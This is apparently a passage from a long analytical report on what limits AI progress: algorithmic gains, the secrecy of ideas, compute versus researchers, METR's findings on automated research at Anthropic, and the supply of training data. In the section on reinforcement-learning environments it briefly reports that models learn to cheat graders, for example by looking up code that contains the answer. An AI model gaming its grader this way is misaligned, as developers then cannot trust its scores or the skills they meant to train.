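A smaller company that trains at 10^24 FLOP today is far beyond the scale of these experiments and already gets most of the transformer's benefit. Its disadvantage against a leader at 10^26 FLOP depends on whether newer ideas also help more at larger scale, and there is less evidence on that. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs give a twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and find that it grows with compute. Reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to work poorly in small models, though nobody has measured how its benefit changes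 with scale.

Algorithmic gains that depend on larger training runs cannot explain why capabilities rose quickly in 2025, when training compute grew little. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause. A fixed cap on compute would still weaken over time, but more slowly than a tenfold yearly gain implies, because some of that gain would stop when compute stopped growing.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

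*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes (February 2026), argues that the often-cited figures of three- or fourfold a year describe different things, though they seem to confirm one another. The 2024 study measured training efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found about threefold a year, but it measured the fall in the cost of running a model at a given quality, which Byrnes attributes mainly to distillation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed at fourfold a year for better designs and more efficient use of hardware combined.

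Byrnes sorts the improvements into five groups.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Mixture-of-experts, better optimisers | Under 10-fold since 2018, besides the transformer and Chinchilla |
| Ability to handle long texts | Attention methods that need less memory | Probably very important, no figure |
| Engineering for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision numbers | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
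| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Important, no overall figure |
| New abilities | Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

Gains in the hardware group are easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips but can use only 40% of their peak speed, down from 60%, because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then restore the 60%. They might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who multiplied that by the growth in chips would overstate the company's progress, because the engineers only made the new chips as useful as the old ones. Such work can be essential without producing a lasting exponential trend, since no cluster can exceed its peak speed.

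As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better learning methods 5-fold, engineering 2.5-fold and data 8-fold. He chose these factors to fit the 600-fold total, so only the total is reliable, and he says he has never trained a language model. But if the hardware figure is about right, the other factors together cut the cost 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is close to Patel and Han's result for small models and far below the estimates for larger ones, as expected if gains grow with scale.

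### How long ideas stay secret

An idea gives its discoverer an advantage only until others learn it. Google researchers published the transformer, so anyone could use it. Other advances stayed private for a while. Buck Shlegeris writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both knew of the Chinchilla correction before Google DeepMind published it. OpenAI also had an early form of its reasoning method by November 2023 but did not release o1 until September 2024, and competitors soon followed.

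Anyone can inspect the design of an open-weight model, and Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, says outsiders can also learn about reinforcement learning from these models. The leading closed laboratories keep more secret, including how they train their best reasoning models and shape a model's character.

In May 2026 Shlegeris guessed that working inside a leading company would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff he asked gave similar answers. He was judging information useful for safety, and he is unusually well connected, so a typical competitor might be further behind. His guess still allows a rough estimate of how much secrecy helps a company. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, keeping the latest 2.5 months of progress private is equivalent to having 1.6 times as much compute. Keeping all progress private for ten months,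 about as long as OpenAI kept its reasoning method secret, would be equivalent to having nearly seven times as much.

In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner took a very different view in *Lock down the labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger, and that the laboratories guarded them so badly that a spy could "just go to any SF party". But by the same calculation, a company would have to keep a full year of tenfold progress secret to gain as much as it would from ten times the compute. If secrets leak as easily as he says, none will last that long. His argument supports tighter security better than it explains what has separated companies so far.

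Some advantages do last. Mertens and colleagues averaged each company's advantage over two and a half years and found that differences between companies explained 14% to 34% of the variation in scores, depending on the sample. But those differences include private data, teacher models and good engineering as well as secret algorithms. Skilled people who change employers can take some of their knowledge of algorithms and engineering with them, but not the company's data or models.

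Claims that leads now last only weeks warrant caution. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* noted in early 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5, a model comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, within a week of Opus 4.6's release. Z.ai could not have trained a large model in a week, so it must have done most of the work before Opus 4.6 came out. The timing suggests that the two companies reached similar methods independently or from common sources, so the short gap does not show how fast Anthropic's newest ideas spread.

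Companies' secrets may last longer in future. Competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training them, whereas OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months after pretraining. Shlegeris expects long delays to return if one company's AI systems speed up its research so much that it pulls clearly ahead. That company could keep its best models for internal use, and its competitors would then be unable to study those models or train on their answers.

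## Whether AI research is limited by experiments or by researchers

Discovering a new algorithm takes researchers with ideas and compute to test them. A company short of chips can make progress by hiring if researchers are the scarcer input, but not if experiments are. In that case, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would soon run out of useful work. Which input is scarcer hardly matters when either changes a little, because more of either one helps. It matters a great deal when one changes tenfold or more, but the evidence about changes that large is weak.

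### What companies spend on experiments

Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only about 10% to 23% of research compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu). They put the rest at about $4.5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, and at roughly $190 million at Z.ai and $110 million at MiniMax over a slightly later twelve-month period.

MiniMax's share for final runs is the highest of the three, but it is less unusual than it looks. Much of it comes from a video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu could only estimate that model's training cost at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%, or somewhat more, because the spending on research for those models should also be subtracted from the total.

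The share of a research budget spent on experiments gives a rough idea of how much more experiments would help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a standard result from economics. If a company divides its budget well, 1% more of an input raises output by 1% times that input's share of spending. If experiments took 60% of a research budget, 10% more of them would raise research output by about 6%. But companies may divide their budgets badly, and the rule applies only to small changes.

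### A formula for people and compute

For larger changes, economists often use a formula with a "constant elasticity of substitution":

research output = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Both inputs are set to 1 at today's level, so output also starts at 1. The equal weights are a simplification. The exponent ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, the two are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the inputs multiply, as in Greenblatt's model of software progress. Below 0, the scarcer input limits output, and when ρ is very negative, the inputs are needed in almost fixed proportions.

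Suppose the number of researchers rises tenfold and compute stays constant. If ρ is −0.4, labour^ρ is 10^(−0.4), or about 0.40. The average of this and the compute term, which stays at 1, is 0.70, so research output is 0.70^(−2.5), or about 2.4 times today's. If ρ is near 0, output rises by a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.2. The table gives research output as a multiple of today's.

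| Researchers, with compute constant | ρ = −0.4 | ρ near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | No limit |

The two columns are almost the same for a doubling and very different for a hundredfold increase.

The value of ρ also determines whether more researchers can make up for lost compute. If ρ is near 0, a company that lost nine-tenths of its compute could restore its output with ten times as many researchers. If ρ is −0.4, compute would be a binding input, because no number of researchers could bring the company's output above 57% of its former level.

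### Why the estimates conflict

Most published values of ρ come from outside AI. Tadepalli uses a baseline equivalent to ρ = −0.64, with a range from strictly fixed proportions up to about −0.2. The baseline comes from a model of AI automation. Such models draw on studies of how capital replaces labour across the economy, which may be a poor guide to AI research.

In 2025, two economists tried to measure directly how easily compute can replace researchers, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. If the two are good substitutes, companies should switch heavily to the cheaper one. The economists found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that when compute became 1% cheaper relative to staff, companies used 2.58% more of it per employee. That corresponds to a ρ of about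 0.6, which would mean compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

They then measured compute by how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run it could support. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that compute and researchers are needed in fixed proportions. The result reversed because each operation had become cheaper while each frontier-sized experiment had become more expensive as frontier models grew. Companies spent more on compute throughout. The first measure suggests they were buying more compute as its price fell, while the second suggests they needed frontier-sized experiments enough to keep paying for them as the price rose.

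The data are too limited to show which measure is right. The economists had OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute only for 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. In doing so, they practically assumed that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, which is one of the things they needed to measure. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both economists, call the findings inconclusive.

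One objection to strongly negative values of ρ is historical. Between 2012 and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million, while research labour at the frontier grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were in balance in 2012 and ρ was −0.4, researchers would now be so scarce relative to compute that doubling a company's compute would raise its research output by only about 1.5%. Yet researchers keep asking for more chips, and companies keep buying them.

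Defenders of a negative ρ reply that research compute should be measured relative to the size of frontier training runs. A laboratory's research compute has grown enormously, but frontier runs have too, so the number of experiments it can run at, say, 1% of frontier scale may have stayed flat or fallen. Growth in labour also looks smaller after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. With these adjustments, neither input has grown much more than the other, and a ρ of −0.4 fits the past decade. This reply works only if researchers learn little about large models from small experiments, so the dispute depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful.

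### The compute behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) collected evidence on this by cataloguing 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, since some methods need many chips at once but only briefly. The table gives four examples, with hardware converted to H100s.

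| Innovation | Purpose | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 H100s |
| Transformer | Basic design of the model | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 H100s |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up part of the calculation | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 H100s |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50 H100s |

Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could know the result would be as good without training a model. They did need enough chips to check that the method worked at scale, as with ZeRO.

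Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible with no more operations than GPT-2's training used, and a similar share with no more than eight H100s. Both caps are tiny by current standards. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

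The compute and hardware needed for each innovation are rising, however. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold. Cheaper chips explain only part of this, because the computing power a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A compute cap that would have allowed half of past innovations would allow far fewer future ones.

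But frontier training compute has grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. The experiments that introduced new methods therefore shrank relative to frontier models by roughly half each year. This suggests that researchers can discover a lot without running experiments near frontier scale.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which lead it to underestimate how much compute innovation took. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, not the failed ones. If a laboratory tries ten ideas for each one that works, the compute allowed under a cap has to cover all ten. He also left out later tests at larger scale, which can take much more compute than the original experiments. Alex Paino's remark about ideas that look good only at small scale suggests that a frontier developer can't skip those tests.

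Other gaps are harder to assess. The catalogue has no innovations from closed models, whose developers work at the largest scales. It also omits post-training, which used to need much less compute than pretraining but now includes large-scale reinforcement learning. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because researchers under a compute cap would design smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Some of the innovations that the cap appears to rule out might therefore still have been possible.

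The catalogue also gives every innovation equal weight. The transformer took almost no compute to discover, but Gundlach and colleagues showed that its advantage grows with the size of the training run. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have let Google invent it but prevented anyone from gaining most of its benefit. Barnett's results are good evidence that many ideas could still be discovered under a strict cap, but much weaker evidence about how fast a frontier company would advance if it lost most of its research compute.

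### AI researchers run on chips

The distinction between researchers and compute as limits on AI research is becoming less clear. A company can now use a chip to run an experiment or to run an AI system that designs experiments, writes the code and analyses the results. The number of copies of this system it can run is the compute it sets aside for them divided by the compute each copy needs. A shortage of talent therefore becomes partly a shortage of chips, which have to be divided between the AI systems and their experiments.

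According to Anthropic figures compiled by the website Globaia, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal research platform in August 2026. Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and estimated that Claude led 26% of the work, up from 1% in March. Claude "led" a task if it did most of it and a person approved the result. None of the work was fully automated. Anthropic relied partly on Claude for these ratings, though they were within one level of staff ratings on a six-level scale 97% of the time.

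According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less. Without the starting figure, outsiders cannot tell whether agents now use a trivial or a large part of OpenAI's research compute.

People can still limit research if AI cannot do some of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. If AI could do half of them, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90%, the limit would be about 370-fold. According to Epoch AI's ratings of work at frontier companies, AI already leads in writing code and launching runs, while people still choose what to work on and how to allocate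 compute, so those choices might be among the tasks that remain for people.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence on whether this is speeding up research. METR found that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though according to Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

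METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also observed no strongly diminishing returns. AI speeds up research mainly by helping researchers. METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

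The report also contains reasons for doubt. The estimate falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica notes. METR says this lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has since been catching up, or too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the work and may have missed some. Anthropic said it redacted evidence to avoid helping other developers.

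A one-time jump would also fit the data, as Globaia notes, citing writers at the publication Scheme. These writers suggest that the real speed-up could be 1.2- to 1.5-fold if the jump came from one bigger training run. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Growth in research compute, however, may explain part of it.

METR's finding about bottlenecks is a forecast for Anthropic while its supply of chips is growing rapidly. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute is growing fourfold a year. The forecast does not cover what would happen if that growth stopped.

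People who accept METR's estimate still disagree about what it implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it only plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

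### Whether automated research would stall

Much of the debate concerns a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Over that span, Anthropic's engineers went from little measurable benefit from AI to a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required research to become about nine times as productive.

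The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put Anthropic even further below the threshold. But the gain per point appears to be rising, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Tadepalli's simulations are more evenly split, with a self-sustaining acceleration occurring in 49% of them. The outcome depended mostly on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run. He warns that 49% is not a probability. His model deliberately leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't be used to determine whether a lack of experiments would stop an acceleration. Including that compute could only make an acceleration harder to sustain.

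In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the opposite assumption, that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own projections of its compute, they expect AI to manage month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the earlier trend implied.

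One part of this was checked on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods stay the same and only the size of the training run changes. The time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. That supports the claim that bigger training runs lengthen time horizons, but it does not test the assumption that researchers contribute nothing.

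When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year, too slowly to contribute much. The number of AI researchers could grow faster. By the same equation, if compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about eightfold a year to keep progress at its old pace. No company could hire that fast, but it might be able to increase the number of AI agents it runs at that rate, at least for a while. The equation assumes that the inputs multiply. With a ρ of −0.4, extra labour would lose its value much sooner.

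Those who doubt that research would stall compare OpenAI with a hypothetical company that has the same chips, but whose researchers think ten times more slowly and are at best as good as OpenAI's median employee. That company would surely advance much more slowly than OpenAI. By the same reasoning, researchers who were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and as good as its best, should advance much more quickly. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefit of better research stopped at exactly the present human level. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, catch mistakes before a run begins, and work on the kinds of improvement that took negligible compute in Barnett's catalogue.

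Those who think experiments are the limit usually point out that real researchers complain of having too few chips, whereas much slower researchers would not have time to use the chips they had. Some experiments also take weeks however clever their designer is, and each may depend on the result of the one before. Easy gains run out too. If software already uses half of a chip's peak speed, better use of that chip can at most double the software's speed. Some algorithms help only in larger training runs, which a company with fixed computing power could not carry out.

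The thought experiment strongly suggests that AI researchers could speed up progress at least somewhat with a fixed supply of chips, but it does not show by how much. A threefold limit would have very different consequences from a thirtyfold one.

### Experiments that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the trade-off between labour and experimental compute inside AI companies. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. This is expensive, so they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

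The survey could show whether strict fixed proportions are wrong, but little else. As the earlier table shows, doubling the researchers multiplies output by 1.38 if ρ is −0.4 and by 1.41 if it is near 0, and no manager can guess that precisely. Telling these values apart requires a much larger change in the number of researchers. AI labour makes that practical, because a company could give some teams 100 times as many agents as others while giving every team the same compute for experiments. The formula then predicts a fourfold gain if ρ is −0.4 and a tenfold gain if it is near 0.

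Such a test would have to last long enough to show whether the teams' ideas work in larger models, since agents might produce many small improvements that fail at larger scale. It would also have to count the chips the agents run on, because otherwise the effect of extra compute could be attributed to extra labour. Only the companies can run the test, and a company that redacts evidence to avoid helping its competitors may not publish the result.

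## Training data

Every experiment and training run also needs data, which comes in four very different kinds: public text, private collections, work that experts produce to order, and automatically graded tasks for reinforcement learning. Public text is cheap and easy to copy, so a lack of it rarely holds back developers that are catching up. Leading developers have more trouble getting enough good tasks. Private collections have so far made little visible difference to either group.

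### Who can get each kind of data

| Kind of data | Who can get it | Price | Whether others can copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text and code | Anyone | Free to download, but cleaning it takes work | Yes |
| Private collections | The owner and its chosen partners | Negotiated and seldom published | Only if the owner releases or loses it |
| Expert work | Any developer that can pay | Mostly the cost of skilled labour | Partly, by training on the finished model's answers |
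| Graded tasks | Developers that buy or build them | Usually $200–$2,000 a task | Easily, but owners keep them secret |

A developer that is catching up can start from text that others have cleaned. The South Korean company SK Telecom trained its model A.X K2 on about 8.2 trillion tokens. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the English web text and code came mainly from collections that Nvidia had published, and the company used open models as well as its own to write more text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the full recipe for a family of six models, four of which were trained on 22 trillion tokens.

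Private collections are harder to get and can be smaller than they sound. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes the release of 983,004 public-domain books from Harvard Library, which Google had scanned. They contain 242 billion tokens, about 1% of what K2-Horizon used. Private messages are another possible source, but in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to use them on a large scale, because of legal obstacles and because the messages are split between competing companies.

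Model developers can buy expert work. The start-up Mercor hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write examples and judge models' answers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Model developers supplied about 91% of that revenue, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of it to contractors.

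### The stock of public text

In 2022, Villalobos and his colleagues predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. They estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Two later findings raise that estimate to between 100 and 250 trillion. Carefully filtered web text turned out to be at least as useful as curated text, which made the stock five times larger. Models could also learn from the same text several times, which multiplied it by another two to five.

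The 2024 estimate is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that developers would fully use this stock between 2026 and 2032.

The 300 trillion figure assumes that models train on the same text more than once. Dividing it by two to five leaves 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text. The Chinese model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the 300 trillion but between a fifth and a half of the distinct text. A follower at that level can still add more data, though less than the 300 trillion figure suggests.

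When the text runs out also depends on how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. The best model for a given amount of training compute needs about 20 tokens for each weight. At that ratio, the stock would be enough for a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 100 times the size of the largest known run, Grok 4's. But companies often train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to serve. Since training compute is 6 × weights × tokens, the text a run needs is:

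tokens = √(compute × tokens per weight / 6)

A pretraining run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about Grok 4's total training compute, would need 41 trillion tokens at the usual optimum of 20 tokens per weight, but 410 trillion at 2,000 per weight. Patel and Han say that frontier models use up to 100 times the optimal ratio. Some leading developers may therefore have already run short of new text, though they do not publish the figures that would confirm it.

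Progress can continue for a time after text runs short. A developer can keep enlarging its models while training them on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate could deliver gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before they level off. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limited text was already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs in 2025, but that reinforcement learning sustained overall progress. Bengio and colleagues, however, list a data shortage among the reasons progress could slow or level off by 2030.

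### Repeated passes and synthetic text

Web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Developers therefore have increasing compute for each token, and one use for it is to train on the same text again.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises the standard result from 2023 that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, but that the benefit then shrinks quickly. After too many passes, a model overfits, meaning it learns the particulars of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

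Better methods postpone overfitting. Kim and colleagues trained their models on only 200 million tokens, but penalised large weights up to 30 times as strongly as usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well.

In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on one billion tokens. With a standard batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update), the model stopped improving after 8 passes. Smaller batches raised the limit to 20 passes, and further changes, such as dividing the documents differently on every pass, raised it to 32. These numbers measure how long repetition keeps helping, not how much new text it replaces.

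Smaller batches also mean more updates, which run one after another. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text could take more than 20 years to reach its best result with small batches. A developer would have to accept a worse model by stopping much earlier or using larger batches. The experiments also used only about 1/30,000 as much text as DeepSeek did. Repetition is a partial substitute for new text, and it helps most if a developer has plenty of compute.

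Developers can also use models to write new training text. Meta researchers trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). At the larger data budgets, training reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster when a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model than when all of it was ordinary web text. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. Mixtures that included textbooks written by a model showed signs of "model collapse", in which models get worse by training on other models' output. The gains therefore depended on a supply of human writing.

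Researchers who work on the data shortage sometimes describe it as the main constraint. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) states that compute is no longer the primary bottleneck. That claim is hard to reconcile with Chinese buyers paying five to six times the American price for banned chips.

### Whether better data explains most progress

Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that most of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that.

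Millidge also pointed to spending on data, putting the yearly revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. This spending shows that the companies expect data to help, but not how much of their past progress came from it. Millidge called his argument "theoretically just vibes" and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

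Patel and Han later ran a small version of that test. At 10^19 FLOP, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes a 12-fold efficiency gain between 2019 and 2025 to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but changing data and models together improved efficiency only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

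The gains therefore seem to overlap, and data's share depends on which change comes first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 baseline, switching to the new data first gives a 12-fold gain, which the new model then multiplies by only 1.25. Switching to the new model first gives a 3.7-fold gain, which the new data then multiplies by about four. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the total gain.

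Even the lower figure may not apply to frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for a large model, which can also learn from mediocre text. Their results also depend on the benchmarks they used, which were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice. On these benchmarks, training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and patents, gave worse results than training on a much smaller set of web pages linked from Reddit. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic text and expert work, which are central to Millidge's argument.

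One common objection to that argument is that Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gains to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. But they measured how well models predict text, and better data should mainly improve results on tests of particular skills. Their result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of data either way.

The second objection is stronger. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found gains of roughly four- to eightfold a year in comparisons based on Meta's Llama models. Epoch AI cites such studies as a reason to doubt that synthetic data and distillation can explain the whole trend. Better filtering and expert examples could still have contributed.

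Better data is probably a major source of progress, but no experiment has measured how much of the progress at the frontier comes from it. Gains from better public collections spread quickly to competitors because anyone can download the data, while expert examples stay with the developer that paid for them.

### What leading laboratories buy

An RL environment is a simulated workplace in which a model practises. It might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, a shopping website or a folder of code. Each task pairs an instruction, such as "make a table of revenue by region", with an automatic grader that scores the result.

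In January 2026, Barber and Denain published what they had learned from 18 people at frontier laboratories, newer AI companies and start-ups that sell environments. Laboratories first bought mathematics and coding tasks. Demand has since grown for office tasks, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, and for longer tasks that involve several programs.

A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. One copy may support hundreds of tasks. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, which suggests that sellers otherwise expect to sell the same work to several customers.

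The interviewees said that good tasks were scarce. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy but managing them and checking their work is hard. Contractors may secretly use a language model to do the work. Models also learn to cheat the grader, for example by looking up a later version of the code that contains the answer. Removing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

Tasks must also have the right difficulty. The training method compares successful attempts with failed ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 2%, a model that makes 64 attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^64). As the model improves, the task becomes too easy and the developer needs a harder one.

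Bad tasks waste compute as well as money. Mechanize, a company that makes environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, more than most tasks cost to buy. More chips can't make up for bad tasks, so a shortage of good ones comes closer to limiting leading developers than a shortage of any other kind of data.

The main reason for doubt is that many of the interviewees sell environments and benefit if customers think good ones are scarce. Spending on tasks is also still small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's research compute for 2026 was likely to cost about $19 billion. Villalobos and colleagues expected spending on data to overtake spending on compute if data became the bottleneck, but it has not done so. Spending might stay low even if data is the bottleneck,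 though, because with too few people able to check tasks, extra money would mostly buy bad tasks.

One founder said that developers further behind are more interested in worked examples to imitate, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up. A better supply of tasks would probably be of limited use to these developers without the engineering and compute to train on it.

### Whether data would stop an acceleration

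Forethought's September 2026 analysis asks whether a lack of data could prevent a self-sustaining acceleration of AI research. It considers four possible bottlenecks.

- **Learning every job would take too many examples.** Current models need far more practice than people do. Forethought replies that AI researchers could first invent a method that learns as efficiently as a person. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, the method would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.
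- **The amount of training data cannot keep growing exponentially.** Forethought replies that better software means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.
- **Humans cannot supply better-than-human examples.** Developers now improve their data largely by collecting what experts already know. AI systems would have to create anything better themselves, which Forethought agrees is harder. But they could think for longer about each example, and it is often easier to set and check a difficult problem than to solve it.
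- **Nobody has written about techniques that AI has just invented.** Models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use it. A new technique would have none. Forethought replies that AI systems could write this material, at some cost, until they learn efficiently enough not to need it.

Forethought concludes that data would slow an acceleration but not stop it, and would be surprised if the process took more than twice as long. This assumes that AI can already do AI research about as well as people, and Forethought accepts that data might significantly delay reaching that point. Examples of good research judgement are scarcer than examples of good code, so companies might have to record researchers at work or build training environments for every part of the job.

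Forethought says that losing human examples makes each advance harder by about the same amount, so if each step was going to be faster than the last, it still will be. The table tests this claim with invented numbers. It assumes that, without a data problem, the first step would take 12 months and each later step would take 20% less time than the one before.

| Step | No data problem | Every step takes 50% longer | The delay factor starts at 1.5 and grows 30% per step |
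|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 months | 18.0 months | 18.0 months |
| 2 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 19.5 |
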